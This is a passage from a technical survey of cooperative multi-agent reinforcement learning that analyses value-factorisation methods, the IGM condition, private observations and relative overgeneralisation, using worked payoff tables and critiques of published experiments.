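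Pairwise terms suit the permutation game. If the model subtracts 1 for every pair of agents that choose the same action, its total is 0 for every permutation and negative for every other joint action. Its maximisers are therefore exactly the n! best joint actions, although it does not reproduce the payoffs, because the game gives the same payoff for one clash as for several.

*PairVDN* (Buzzard, 2025) avoids the convergence problem by arranging the agents in a ring, with one pairwise function for each pair of neighbours. For every possible action of agent 1, the algorithm works along the ring and records the best total so far for each action of the current agent. It then adds the function linking the last agent to agent 1 and selects the best joint action. This finds the exact maximum in about n·m³ steps for n agents with m actions each. For 16 agents with four actions each, that is 1,024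 steps to search 4.3 billion joint actions. The calculation is centralized, so one controller needs every agent's observation.

The ring leaves out pairs of agents that are not neighbours. Take the permutation game with four agents, and suppose that (1,2,3,4) and (1,4,3,2) both maximise the model's value. Agents 2 and 4 are not neighbours, so once the actions of agents 1 and 3 are fixed, the model scores the actions of agents 2 and 4 separately. It therefore gives (1,2,3,2) and (1,4,3,4) the same maximal value, although both have a reward of 0. To avoid this, the ring's maximisers can include only some of the optima, as with utilities in the two-agent game.

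Buzzard tested PairVDN on Box Jump, a task in which box-shaped agents earn reward by building a tall tower. With 16 agents and episodes of 1,000 steps, it averaged 1.294, compared with 1.258 for VDN and 1.225 for random play. The standard deviations were about 0.03, and all the methods did poorly on two other tasks, so these results are only modest support for PairVDN.

No set of pairwise terms can represent every task. Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Graph Policies*, give the example of three or more agents who earn 1 when an even number of them choose action 1. For three agents, add the payoffs of joint actions with an even number of 1s and subtract the others. Any sum of utilities and pairwise terms gives 0, because each term ignores at least one agent and cancels out. This game gives 4. (The paper's calculation gives −2 because of a sign error, but its conclusion holds.)

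### Action-Graph Policies

Gupta and colleagues make the agents' choices depend on each other through their inputs. Their network builds a node for each pair of agent and action from that agent's observation. Attention layers pass information between all the nodes, and the network then summarises each agent's nodes in a context. Each agent scores its actions using its observation and its context, and all the agents act at once.

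This method needs the agents to share encoded observations before every action. Its computation grows with the square of the number of nodes, so ten agents with ten actions each have 100 nodes and require 10,000 attention weights per head in each layer. It avoids the delay of having agents act in turn and the search over joint actions.

Gupta and colleagues claim that the resulting joint policies are strictly more expressive than independent ones. That is true when the contexts carry information that an agent would otherwise lack. But each agent still chooses independently given its context, and their proofs use games without observations, where the contexts are constant. Although the network in the proof is supposed to compute a shared random choice as a deterministic function of the graph, a deterministic function cannot supply randomness. In the differing-actions game, the network as described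 would give both agents the same scores, because they share parameters and have identical observations. Agent labels would let them commit to one optimum, and a shared random signal would let them alternate between the two.

The same issue affects the paper's example of five drones, exactly two of which must climb. The paper gives 34.6% as the best success rate for independent policies, but this assumes every drone climbs with the same probability. If two particular drones always climb and the others never do, the team succeeds every time.

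In the main experiment on Action-Graph Policies, the two agents with the highest private signals out of six should act, which makes the task harder to solve in advance. Action-Graph Policies succeeded 95.7% of the time, compared with 23% for QMIX and 45% for deep coordination graphs. The advantage over QMIX comes partly from sharing the signals, which QMIX agents cannot do when they act.

### When a value is not the sum of the utilities

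Gupta and colleagues also argue that greedy agents can fail even when a value decomposition is exact. Their example gives two agents utilities of 0 and 1 for actions 0 and 1, and adds a pairwise term:

| Joint action | Sum of utilities | Pairwise term | Q_tot |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (0,1) | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| (1,1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Greedy agents choose (1,1) and get 2, although (0,0) is worth 3. They ignore the pairwise term, without which the decomposition would not be exact. If Q_tot were the sum of the utilities, (1,1) would be the best joint action.

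The failure comes from fitting the values with the whole function but choosing actions with only part of it. Message passing would use the pairwise term and choose (0,0). Agents that act separately could also play the best joint action, because the table has a single best cell and suitable utilities therefore exist. Even an additive model trained on uniform data would find them, since action 0 averages 1 in value and action 1 averages 0.5.

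### Dropping the condition

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Self-Awareness Value Decomposition Framework without IGM for Cooperative MARL*, drop the IGM condition but keep decentralised execution. In their framework, DAVE, each agent has a utility network, which feeds an unrestricted mixer, and a separate policy network, which chooses the agent's actions. During training, the algorithm samples M joint actions from the policies, finds the one with the highest Q_tot, and trains each policy to make its part of that joint action more likely.

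If the current policies produce the best joint action with probability p, a sample of M joint actions contains it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^M. With uniform policies and M = 100, the sample almost certainly contains it in the 8/−12 game. With ten agents and ten actions each, the chance falls to about one in 100 million, so the search depends on policies that already favor the best joint action. DAVE therefore also rewards unfamiliar joint actions early in training. On StarCraft, DAVE failed with M = 1 and did well with M = 10, and larger samples brought diminishing gains.

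The methods differ mainly in where they put the cost of coordination:

| Method | What agents share when acting | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential policies | earlier agents' actions | n choices, one after another |
| Deep coordination graphs | messages between neighbours | k·m·(n + m)·E steps |
| PairVDN | all observations, with a controller | n·m³ steps |
| Action-Graph Policies | encoded observations | attention over (n·m)² pairs of nodes |
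| DAVE | nothing | M evaluations of the mixer, in training only |

Because DAVE's agents still act independently, they have to commit to one optimum in the differing-actions game. The unrestricted mixer can value both optima correctly, and whichever scores slightly higher becomes the policies' training target. If that ranking kept changing, the policies would receive conflicting targets and could keep choosing each action with probability near one half, which fails about half the time.

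Xu and colleagues tested versions of the 8/−12 game in which (B,B) and (C,C) pay up to 7.5. DAVE found (A,A) in all of them within 400 interactions, and none of the baselines did. On StarCraft, it was the only method with a median win rate above zero on the map where six Hydralisks face eight Zealots. But the baselines used the default settings of an older library, and tuning raised QMIX to 93% on that map in the study described earlier. The SMACv2 results are more convincing because Xu and colleagues used the tuned library's settings, and DAVE still beat QMIX in most scenarios.

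They also tried QMIX with its constraint removed, and it failed on almost every StarCraft task. The unconstrained mixer in *Beyond Monotonicity* did well, however. Hu and colleagues also studied changes to the training targets and exploration meant to address the problems that removing the constraint creates, and these changes may explain some of the difference.

Hu and colleagues support their result with a proof that, under nearly greedy exploration, solutions that fit every payoff but violate the IGM condition are unstable. The proof assumes a single best joint action, so it does not cover the differing-actions game. Its reasoning may still apply there, because when both agents choose the same action, either can raise the payoff by switching alone.

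## When agents see different things

In the payoff tables so far, all agents had the same information. Private observations add a new difficulty. Suppose agent 1 sees the result of a fair coin flip, and agent 2, which cannot see it, has to name the side facing up. The team earns 1 if agent 2 is right and 0 otherwise. Agent 1 has no choice to make and cannot signal to agent 2.

A chooser who knew everything would earn 1 every time. Agent 2's history is the same whichever side is up, so it must follow the same rule in both cases. If it says "heads" with probability p, it is right with probability p/2 + (1 − p)/2, which is 0.5 for every p, so no separate policies can earn more than 0.5 on average.

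The game has two joint histories, one for each side of the coin. The best joint action has agent 2 say "heads" at one and "tails" at the other. Agent 2's utility depends only on its own history, which is the same at both, so its greedy actions are also the same at both. The equality version of the IGM condition fails because it requires "heads" to be the only greedy action at one joint history and "tails" the only one at the other. The subset version fails too, because agent 2 always has at least one greedy action and none of its actions is best at both joint histories. The game is therefore not factorisable, although each joint history on its own is a table with one best cell.

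### What separate agents could earn at best

The agents earn 0.5 less than the all-knowing chooser, but no way of training separate agents could recover that loss. To see where a loss comes from, it helps to put the possible returns in order:

chooser who sees the state ≥ team that pools its histories ≥ best separate policies ≥ trained team.

The first three are in this order because a chooser with extra information can always ignore it. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2008) uses the same reasoning to show that the value computed for a chooser who sees the state is an upper bound on the optimal value of a Dec-POMDP. The fair benchmark for a trained team is the best separate policies, since only the gap below them can be attributed to the training method.

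Changing who sees the coin moves the loss from one gap to another:

| Who sees the coin | Chooser who sees the state | Team that pools its histories | Best separate policies | Can utilities meet the IGM condition for Q_jt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither agent | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| Agent 1 only | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | no |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

If neither agent sees the coin, both answers are worth 0.5 at the only joint history, so an agent that is indifferent between them meets the condition.

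Choosing greedily from utilities does not by itself lower the best return the agents can reach here. In a task with a fixed number of steps and finitely many actions and observations, at least one optimal set of separate policies is deterministic, because an agent that randomises can switch to the best of its options without lowering the team's return. If utilities are 1 for the actions these policies prescribe and 0 for all others, as in the earlier payoff tables, greedy agents carry out the policies. The IGM condition for Q_jt fails in the coin game because it requires separate agents to match the choices of a team that pools its histories.

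Lin, Debord and colleagues (2019) describe the same obstacle in *CESMA* without using the IGM condition. They train a central expert that sees everything, then train separate agents to imitate it. An agent cannot always match the expert when two situations look the same to the agent but the expert would act differently in them. Lin and colleagues say that this problem affects any multi-agent training algorithm. They bound how much worse the imitators perform than the expert, up to a constant, by Tε, where T is the number of steps and ε is the average rate at which the best available imitators disagree with the expert.

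They conclude that decentralising always causes a loss when such situations occur, but an upper bound cannot show that, and in their own experiments the loss was sometimes negligible. An agent can also disagree with the expert and lose nothing if both actions are equally good. In their analysis of communication, this source of loss disappears if the message an agent receives differs whenever the expert's choice would differ. In the coin game, one bit from agent 1 would be enough.

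### Lossy decomposition

Hong, Jin and Tang (2022), in *Rethinking Individual Global Max in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the loss to the IGM condition itself. They write the condition with the true state s on the left and the agents' own histories on the right:

argmax_a Q_tot(s, a) = ( argmax_{a_1} Q_1(h_1, a_1), …, argmax_{a_n} Q_n(h_n, a_n) ).

An agent's observation is insufficient if the state can change while the observation stays the same. The decomposition is lossy if, at some state, the agents' greedy actions differ from the joint action that maximises Q_tot.

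Their proof takes two states, s_1 and s_2, that give the agents the same observations, so the agents' greedy actions are the same in both. If the decomposition were lossless, those actions would be the best joint action in both states. Any Q_tot for which the two states do not share a best joint action is therefore a counterexample.

Two such states can share a best joint action, for example if they differ only in the health of an enemy that every agent should attack anyway. Hong and colleagues' claim that this cannot happen in practice is therefore too strong. The proposition needs only one joint function for which the best actions differ between the states, and the coin game provides one.

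The more serious problem is that Hong and colleagues put the state on the left-hand side of the condition, where Son and colleagues had the joint history. If the two states look the same to every agent, they also look the same to a team that pools its histories, as in the version of the game where neither agent sees the coin. That version is lossy under Hong and colleagues' definition, although the original condition holds and no team without the missing information could do better. When only agent 1 sees the coin, the condition fails under both definitions. Hong and colleagues' notion of loss therefore combines the loss from information that nobody on the team has with the loss from information that teammates cannot share.

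### How the error spreads through training

Hong and colleagues also argue that the loss grows during training, because Q-learning targets carry errors at later steps back to earlier ones. They write the total error at step t as

Σ γ^(i−t) [error_dec(i) + error_other(i)], summed from i = t to the end of the episode,

where error_dec comes from the lossy decomposition and error_other from everything else, such as noise and limited networks. With γ = 0.9 and a decomposition error of 0.1 at each of 20 remaining steps, the decomposition part of the sum is 0.88.

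The formula is crude. Errors with opposite signs can cancel, and the definition of lossy decomposition concerns the choice of action, so it does not determine how large any error in value will be. But the mechanism is real, as the coin game shows with one change. If agent 2 can also pass for a certain reward of 0.6, an all-knowing chooser still gets 1, but the best separate policy is now to pass.

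Suppose QMIX trains on data in which agent 2 picks its three actions equally often. Its mixer receives the true state, so it can combine the utilities differently for each side of the coin, but agent 2's ranking of its actions is the same for both sides. The best fit ranks "heads" first, "pass" second and "tails" last, or the mirror image of this:

| Agent 2's action | Payoff if heads | Payoff if tails | Average payoff | Fit if heads | Fit if tails | Average fit |
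|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Pass | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| "Tails" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

This fit has a total squared error of 0.51, compared with 0.58 for the best fit that ranks passing first. Agent 2 therefore says "heads" and earns 0.5 on average, while the model estimates 0.77. Suppose that at an earlier step the team can choose between this game and a certain reward of 0.7. Ignoring discounting, the training target favours the game, although agents acting separately can earn at most 0.6 from it. VDN, whose sum has no state input, learns values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 for the three actions, so it passes.

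### IGM-DA: learning from experts that see the state

Hong and colleagues proposed IGM-DA, which trains two sets of agents so that missing information doesn't affect the Q-learning updates. The expert agents see the full state, and an ordinary mixer such as QMIX's combines their utilities. The learner agents see only what they will see during execution and imitate the experts.

The learners act in the environment and store their experience. At regular intervals the algorithm draws a batch of this experience, updates the experts by Q-learning, and trains the learners to reproduce the experts' choices in the same situations. This follows an imitation method called DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which the expert labels the situations that the learner reaches. The simpler alternative, behavioural cloning, trains on situations that the expert reaches, so a learner that makes mistakes soon ends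 up in situations it wasn't trained on. On the hardest map in the experiments below, cloning did far worse than DAgger.

The experts' updates no longer depend on private observations, so Hong and colleagues argue that the decomposition error enters only once, when the learners copy the experts. The total error becomes Σ γ^(i−t) error_other(i) + error_dec(t). In the example with 20 steps, the decomposition error falls from 0.88 to 0.1.

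This describes errors in estimated values. The learners still have to act on partial information at every step, and the reward they lose can add up over an episode, which is why Lin and colleagues' bound for imitators grows with the number of steps.

The way the learners copy the experts is also a weakness, because it accounts for how often an action is right but not for how much is at stake. Hong and colleagues derive the learner's best utility for an action as the share of sampled states, among those that look the same to the learner, in which the expert would take that action. In the coin game with passing, the experts always name the correct side, so the learner gives "heads" and "tails" 0.5 each and passing 0. It therefore guesses and earns 0.5 on average, when passing would earn 0.6. If a wrong answer earned −10, guessing would lose 4.5 on average, but the learner would still guess.

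The experts would also value the game at 1 and choose it over the certain 0.7, and learners that copied them would do the same. Training the experts on the learners' data does not prevent this, because the experts' Q-learning targets are still computed as if the experts made the later choices.

*Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) discusses this problem for teacher–student methods in general. A student that lacks the teacher's information learns an average of the teacher's behaviour, which can be far from the best policy available to the student. The paper also describes a second problem that arises when the teacher coordinates the agents' choices. Suppose three agents must choose numbers that add up to 10. The teacher picks 3 or 4 at random for the first agent, always picks 3 for the second, and gives the third whatever is left. Students that copy these choices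 separately succeed only half the time. IGM-DA largely avoids this second problem because its experts also choose separately.

Li and colleagues' own method, MAGPO, keeps the teacher close to what the students can do. In each round the teacher collects data and improves its policy, the students move towards that policy, and the teacher restarts from the students' policy. MAGPO outperformed strong decentralised baselines across 43 tasks. The proof that the students improve in every round assumes that all agents see the full state, so it does not cover the coin game.

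### Six StarCraft maps with no sight

Hong and colleagues tested IGM-DA on StarCraft with the units' sight range cut from 9 to 0, so each agent knew only its own unit's attributes and which actions were available. They added it to QMIX, QPLEX and DMIX, a variant of QMIX that learns a distribution of returns instead of only an average. The table gives win rates in percent, without and then with IGM-DA.

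| Map | QMIX | QPLEX | DMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Marines against 8 | 98.3 → 99.2 | 98.7 → 99.6 | 99.4 → 99.8 |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | 90.2 → 93.3 | 87.0 → 88.3 | 76.2 → 91.7 |
| 5 Marines against 6 | 36.4 → 50.6 | 5.0 → 38.9 | 58.7 → 59.0 |
| 8 Marines against 9 | 33.9 → 70.8 | 36.2 → 64.8 | 64.7 → 64.4 |
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 1.9 → 43.9 | 18.9 → 31.6 | 3.3 → 40.6 |
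| Mixed team of 10 against 12 | 26.2 → 55.4 | 0.0 → 55.4 | 0.0 → 46.2 |
| Average | 47.8 → 68.9 | 41.0 → 63.1 | 50.4 → 67.0 |

The teams trained with and without IGM-DA had the same observations and acted separately, so decentralised control cannot have caused the losses that IGM-DA recovered. With 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots, at least 42 of the 98 percentage points that QMIX lost were due to its training. The IGM condition does not explain the recovered losses either, because the experts in IGM-DA use the same mixers and the learners still act greedily on their own utilities. The remaining losses, about a third of battles on average, could come from missing information or imperfect training, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

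IGM-DA helped less, and less reliably, when units had the usual sight range of 9. It did better than the original method with 5 Marines against 6 but worse with 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots, which Hong and colleagues attribute to the extra learning that imitation requires. They say the benefit was smaller because units with a range of 9 can already see most of what matters. In the battle of 5 Marines against 6, agents trained with IGM-DA and no sight did about as well as ordinary agents with full sight.

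Some of the improvement may also depend on the baselines' settings. Hong and colleagues used the same settings for all methods, but the tuning study described earlier showed how much settings alone can change QMIX's win rate.

In another of their experiments, a single agent had to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole, knowing only which group of squares it was in. Ordinary Q-learning found no workable route, but the version with an expert that saw the exact square did. A single agent has nothing to factorise, so private observations can make Q-learning fail even when the IGM condition plays no part.

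### Mixers that see the state

Hong and colleagues' state-based condition is close to what most code does, since mixers usually receive the true state instead of the joint history. Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues (2025), in *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, examine whether the IGM condition survives this. They write the joint value as Q(h, s, a) and define state-based IGM as

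argmax_{a_1} Q_1(h_1, a_1) × … × argmax_{a_n} Q_n(h_n, a_n) = argmax_a E_{s|h}[Q(h, s, a)].

Here E_{s|h} is the average over the states possible after the joint history h, weighted by their probabilities. The averaging has to come before the maximising. If neither agent sees the coin and agent 2 can pass, the best action in each state is to name the side that is up, but passing has the best average. Hong and colleagues' condition compares the agents' actions with the best action in each state.

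QMIX satisfies the state-based condition. Its mixer is monotonic for every state, so the agents' greedy actions maximise Q_tot in every state and therefore also on average. The same argument works for QPLEX, whose weights on the advantages are positive in every state. The paper's 2024 preprint contains both proofs. They do not apply to Weighted QMIX, whose unrestricted estimate of the joint value can be highest for different actions in different states. Weighted QMIX's theory assumes that every agent sees the full state.

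Marchesini and colleagues conclude that the state introduces no additional bias into QMIX. This is true of the consistency between the utilities and Q_tot, but the state can still change which ranking fits best. Suppose again that neither agent sees the coin. A mixer that receives only histories has a single joint history to fit, so it learns the average payoffs and agent 2 passes. A mixer that receives the state still has the fit in the earlier table, so agent 2 says "heads". The average fit also ranks "heads" first, so state-based IGM holds, yet the team earns 0.5 in a factorisable task where it could earn 0.6. QFIX with the same state input does better because it approaches its smallest possible error, 0.16, by ranking passing first.

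QPLEX and QFIX also lose their IGM-completeness when they take the state as input, as noted earlier. Suppose the coin shows heads, agent 1 has seen it, and both agents must wait one step before agent 2 names it. Waiting is worth 1 if agent 2 saw the coin earlier and 0.5 otherwise. The state contains only the coin's side, so it is the same in both cases. In QFIX, the value of a greedy joint action is b, and if b depends only on the state, it cannot equal both values.

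The additive form, Q+FIX, can tell these two cases apart, because it keeps the value of its base model, which depends on the agents' histories. But its weights on deviations still ignore those histories. Baisero and colleagues and Marchesini and colleagues describe how the common versions differ:

| Mixer | Extra input | Meets the IGM condition | IGM-complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX in PyMARL, PyMARL2 and JaxMARL | state | yes | no, with or without the state |
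| QPLEX as derived | joint history | yes | yes |
| QPLEX in its original code, PyMARL2 and EPyMARL | state | yes | no |
| QFIX as derived | joint history | yes | yes |
| QFIX with both inputs | joint history and state | yes | yes, after averaging over states |
| Q+FIX as tested on SMACv2 | state | yes | no |

The completeness result for QFIX with both inputs applies to the averaged values. Its proof has the networks ignore the state, so it shows that including the state does not reduce what the model can represent, but it gives no reason to include it.

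Marchesini and colleagues' method, DuelMIX, restores the joint history as an input to the mixer and has each agent learn its value and its advantages separately. The preprint gave the history only to the part of the mixer that does not depend on the actions. The published version also uses it in the weights on the advantages, where it can change how much each deviation lowers the joint value. With ten runs per method, DuelMIX had the highest average return on most of seven maps in a lighter version of the StarCraft benchmark. These runs do not isolate the benefit of completeness, because learning values separately could also explain the gain.

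They also tested how much the state helps in practice by replacing it with random noise or a constant vector on three maps, where returns range from 0 to 20. QMIX's return fell from about 16 to between 8 and 13. QPLEX also did worse on two maps but about as well on the third. After further tuning on that map, QPLEX reached 18.0 with noise, 18.3 with a constant and 16.2 with the state, while QMIX still did slightly better with the state. So the evidence that the state is unnecessary comes mainly from QPLEX on one map.

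## Relative overgeneralisation: why agents settle for a safe, inferior choice

In the coin game, the team fell short because agent 2 lacked information that agent 1 had. Agents can also fall short when nothing is hidden, because each judges an action by the reward it earns with teammates who are still exploring. An action that is excellent with the right partner action can then look worse than one that is mediocre whatever the partner does. This effect was known before value factorisation and is clearest in agents that have no mixer.

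### The climbing and penalty games

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied pairs of independent learners. Their two test games became standard. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, list the payoffs, with agent 1's actions in the rows here and k standing for a penalty of zero or less:

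| | Climbing: a | Climbing: b | Climbing: c | Penalty: a | Penalty: b | Penalty: c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 11 | −30 | 0 | 10 | 0 | k |
| **b** | −30 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **c** | 0 | 0 | 5 | k | 0 | 10 |

The best joint action in the climbing game is (a,a), which gives a reward of 11. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, calculate each agent's average reward against a partner that picks at random. Agent 1 gets −6.33 from a, −5.67 from b and 1.67 from c, while agent 2 gets −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67 from the same actions. Both agents therefore start out favouring c, and the team receives 5.

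From (c,c), the agents climb to (b,b) in two steps. While agent 2 keeps playing c, agent 1 earns 6 from b and only 5 from c, so it moves to b. Agent 2 now earns 7 from b and 6 from c, so it follows. They stay at (b,b) because an agent that moved to a alone would cut the payoff from 7 to −30, and one that moved to c alone would not raise it. Claus and Boutilier observed this path in a simulation of 2,500 plays.

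Each step has to wait until the agents have almost stopped exploring. If agent 2 plays c but tries a and b with probability e each, agent 1 gets 6 − 35e from b and 5 − 10e from c on average, so b is better only if e is below 4%. Agent 2 then gains from moving to b only if agent 1's e is below 2.7%.

Claus and Boutilier prove that such learners almost surely converge to an equilibrium, though not necessarily a good one, provided that the learning rate and exploration both decline suitably and the agents never stop trying every action. They also tested joint-action learners, which see each other's actions and estimate the payoff of every cell, but these did little better. They still chose by averaging those payoffs over the partner's past behaviour, so an agent could know that (a,a) yields 11 and still avoid a.

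In the penalty game, action a has an average payoff of (10 + k)/3 against a random partner, compared with 2/3 for action b. The safe action b therefore looks better when k is below −8, and with k = −100 the agents almost always ended at (b,b), where the payoff is 2. With k = −10, however, joint-action learners reached one of the cells with a payoff of 10 when they scored each action by the midpoint between its average and best payoffs.

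Relative overgeneralisation, as Wei and Luke use the term, occurs when agents prefer an inferior equilibrium to the best one because each agent's part in the inferior equilibrium is the better choice against arbitrary actions by the others. The term comes from work on cooperative coevolution, in which each agent has a population of candidate actions and scores each candidate by pairing it with candidates from the other populations. Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013), in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, describe payoffs that form a low, wide hill and a tall, narrow one. Partners drawn at random land on the wide hill more often, so the search drifts there. They add that this favours robustness over optimality, which some problems call for. The safe action may be the right one if teammates will keep making mistakes after training.

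### The threshold in the 8/−12 game

Suppose the partner plays A with probability p. Playing A then earns 8p − 12(1 − p) = 20p − 12 on average, and playing B earns −12p. A is better only if

20p − 12 > −12p, which means p > 3/8.

A partner that picks uniformly among three actions plays A with probability 1/3, just short of the required 3/8. An ε-greedy partner that favours B plays A with probability ε/3, which is at most 1/3. So if both agents favour B, random exploration never leads a learner that averages its rewards to prefer A. Exploration can even make such agents abandon (A,A) after finding it, because an agent that favours A plays it with probability 1 − 2ε/3, which falls below 3/8 once ε exceeds 15/16.

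If the prize is x instead of 8, the condition becomes p > 12/(x + 24). The threshold is 1/3 when x is 12 and about 10% when x is 100. Uniform exploration, which gives p = 1/3, is therefore enough only for prizes above 12, the same limit as for the best additive fit earlier.

The number of actions matters too. With only A and B to choose from, a random partner plays A half the time, so the two-action corner of this game caused no trouble. Wei and Luke write that the effect can arise only if each agent has at least three actions. Under uniform exploration, two agents with two actions each cannot both undervalue their actions in the best cell. But if the partner has come to play A only 30% of the time, B is the better choice even in the two-action corner.

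If everyone has to cooperate, agents in larger teams need more confidence in each teammate before cooperation becomes the better choice. Suppose the team earns 8 when all n agents play A, −12 when some but not all do, and 0 when none does. If each teammate independently plays A with probability p, A is the better choice when (p/(1 − p))^(n−1) > 0.6. The threshold for p is 37.5% with two agents and 45.8% with four, and it approaches 50% as the team grows.

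Matignon and colleagues define a related problem, the shadowed equilibrium, using worst cases. One equilibrium shadows another if one agent deviating from the second can bring a lower reward than any single-agent deviation from the first. In the climbing game, (c,c) shadows both (a,a) and (b,b). The 8/−12 game does not fit the definition, because the worst reward after one agent deviates is −12 from both (A,A) and (B,B). The agents avoid A because it incurs the penalty more often, so the average reward describes the problem better than the worst case does.

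Son and colleagues found that extra exploration hurt VDN and QMIX on a larger task, Gaussian squeeze. Ten agents each choose a level of resource use from 0 to 9, and the team's reward peaks when their weighted total is close to 8. VDN, QMIX and QTRAN all found the optimum when the exploration rate ε declined from 1 to 0.1 during training. When the agents explored fully throughout, QTRAN learned much the same policy, but VDN and QMIX did significantly worse. In a version that added a lower, wider peak near a total of 5, VDN and QMIX learned only an inferior policy even with declining exploration.

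### Learners that discount bad outcomes

An independent learner could instead score each action by its highest possible payoff. In the 8/−12 game, A would score 8 while B and C would each score 0, so both agents would rank A first. In any one-step table with a single best cell, scoring actions this way gives utilities that meet the IGM condition.

Distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller (2000) introduced in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, works this way. An agent updates its estimate for an action only when the new reward plus the discounted value of what follows is higher than the old estimate. It ignores lower results, on the assumption that they come from its partners' exploration. In the 8/−12 game, playing (A,A) once is enough for both agents to learn to prefer A. If they choose actions uniformly at random, the chance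 that they never play (A,A) in 50 rounds is about 0.3%.

In the penalty game, a and c both score 10, so the agents need an extra rule to settle on the same one. Each agent keeps its current choice until another action has a strictly higher estimate, so the pair stays with the first optimum it finds. In the survey by Matignon and colleagues, agents with this rule reached a best cell of the penalty game in every run with k = −100. In their earlier test without the rule, agents succeeded in 50.6% of runs, about what they would achieve by choosing between a and c at random. With both parts, the method provably finds an optimal policy in cooperative tasks where rewards and transitions are deterministic and every agent sees the full state.

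Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat proposed a milder form of optimism in *Hysteretic Q-Learning*. Their agents learn from every outcome but use a learning rate α when the estimate should rise and a smaller rate β when it should fall. With α = 0.1, β = 0.01 and a uniformly random partner, the expected change is zero when the estimate is 4.67 for A and −0.57 for B. A now has the higher estimate if the partner plays it more than about 12.6% of the time, instead of 37.5%. A uniformly random partner does so, but an ε-greedy partner that favours B with ε = 0.1 does not, because it plays A only 3.3% of the time.

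They also tried the method on a pursuit task, in which two predators on a 10 × 10 grid must work together to catch a moving prey. A capture gave a reward of 37.5, and moving onto the prey without support gave a penalty of 25. Hysteretic agents caught as many prey as a central learner that chose joint actions, although each agent's table had 48,510 entries against the central learner's 242,550. Ordinary independent Q-learning did worst. It updated the same entry after supported and unsupported attacks, so its policy kept oscillating.

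Lenient learners start out optimistic and gradually shift to averaging their rewards. Panait and colleagues reason that low rewards carry little information early on, when partners act almost at random, and more once partners have settled. They tested this with coevolution on a payoff surface with a wide peak of 950 and a narrow one of 1,050. They scored each candidate action by its best reward across a sample of partners. With one partner, the final pair of actions earned 960 on average, and with ten it earned 1,042. Starting with ten partners and later dropping to two gave 1,047, significantly better than any fixed number.

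Wei and Luke's version for Q-learning, LMRL2, gives each action a temperature T that starts at 50 and shrinks by 0.5% at every use. The agent always learns from a reward at least as high as its estimate. It learns from a lower one with probability

1 − e^(−1/(θT)),

where θ sets the degree of lenience. With θ = 1, that probability is 2% at the start and 39% once T has fallen to 2, after about 640 uses. The agent also explores less as its temperatures fall, and it becomes fully greedy when their average drops below 2. Wei and Luke added this last switch to avoid numerical overflow but found that it also protects good solutions. In one run without it, the agents had found the best cell by step 2,000 and then lost it, because each agent's continuing exploration made the other's correct action look bad.

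How well lenience works also depends on the partner's learning algorithm. In the climbing game, two LMRL2 agents found the best cell in 9,999 of 10,000 runs. An LMRL2 agent paired with a distributed Q-learner found it in 9,933, but one paired with an ordinary Q-learner found it in only 27. In the penalty game, LMRL2 succeeded in 8,475 runs even with an ordinary Q-learner as its partner.

### Why random rewards defeat optimists

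An optimistic learner cannot tell whether a low reward came from its partner's mistake or from bad luck, or whether a high reward came from a good action or from good luck. In one variant of the climbing game, (b,b) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of a steady 7. The average is still 7, and (a,a) is still the best joint action. However, a learner that remembers only the best outcome of each action eventually values b at 14 and a at 11, so it prefers b. In a harder variant, every joint action has a random reward, and (a,a) gives 10 or 12, while the best outcome of b is still 14.

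Wei and Luke tuned each learner's settings separately for each game, then ran it 10,000 times on all three versions. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended at the best joint action.

| Learner | Fixed rewards | Random rewards at (b,b) | Random rewards everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16.6 | 18.2 | 17.6 |
| Distributed | 100 | 28.2 | 38.7 |
| Hysteretic | 100 | 74.5 | 25.6 |
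| Lenient (LMRL2) | 99.99 | 99.3 | 90.2 |

LMRL2's advantage depended on choosing the right amount of lenience. The tuned θ was ten million for fixed rewards, 1,000 for randomness in one cell and 10 for randomness everywhere. A designer who doesn't know how noisy the task is would have to search for this value. Absolute success rates also vary with the settings. In Matignon and colleagues' survey, hysteretic learners had a 0% success rate on the fully random game. The survey authors' own recursive FMQ, which gives more weight to an action's best reward the more often that reward recurs, reached 58%.

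Random transitions cause the same trouble even when every reward is fixed. In one of Wei and Luke's games, the first joint action determines the chance of reaching a state where the team can earn 10. The chance is 50% after (a,a), 40% after (c,c), 30% after any other combination of b and c, and zero if exactly one agent plays a. All three actions sometimes lead to the 10, so a purely optimistic learner scores them equally. An averaging learner favours c, because with a random partner c reaches that state most often (23.3%) and a least often (16.7%). Distributed Q-learning solved this game in 22.7% of runs, ordinary Q-learning in 53.4% and LMRL2 in 73.3%.

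### The same averaging inside a mixer

A mixer trains on joint actions, so it might seem to avoid this problem. But it fits each joint action in proportion to how often the data contain it. Tao and colleagues write the loss as

L = Σ π(a|h) (Q_tot(h, a) − Q_jt(h, a))²,

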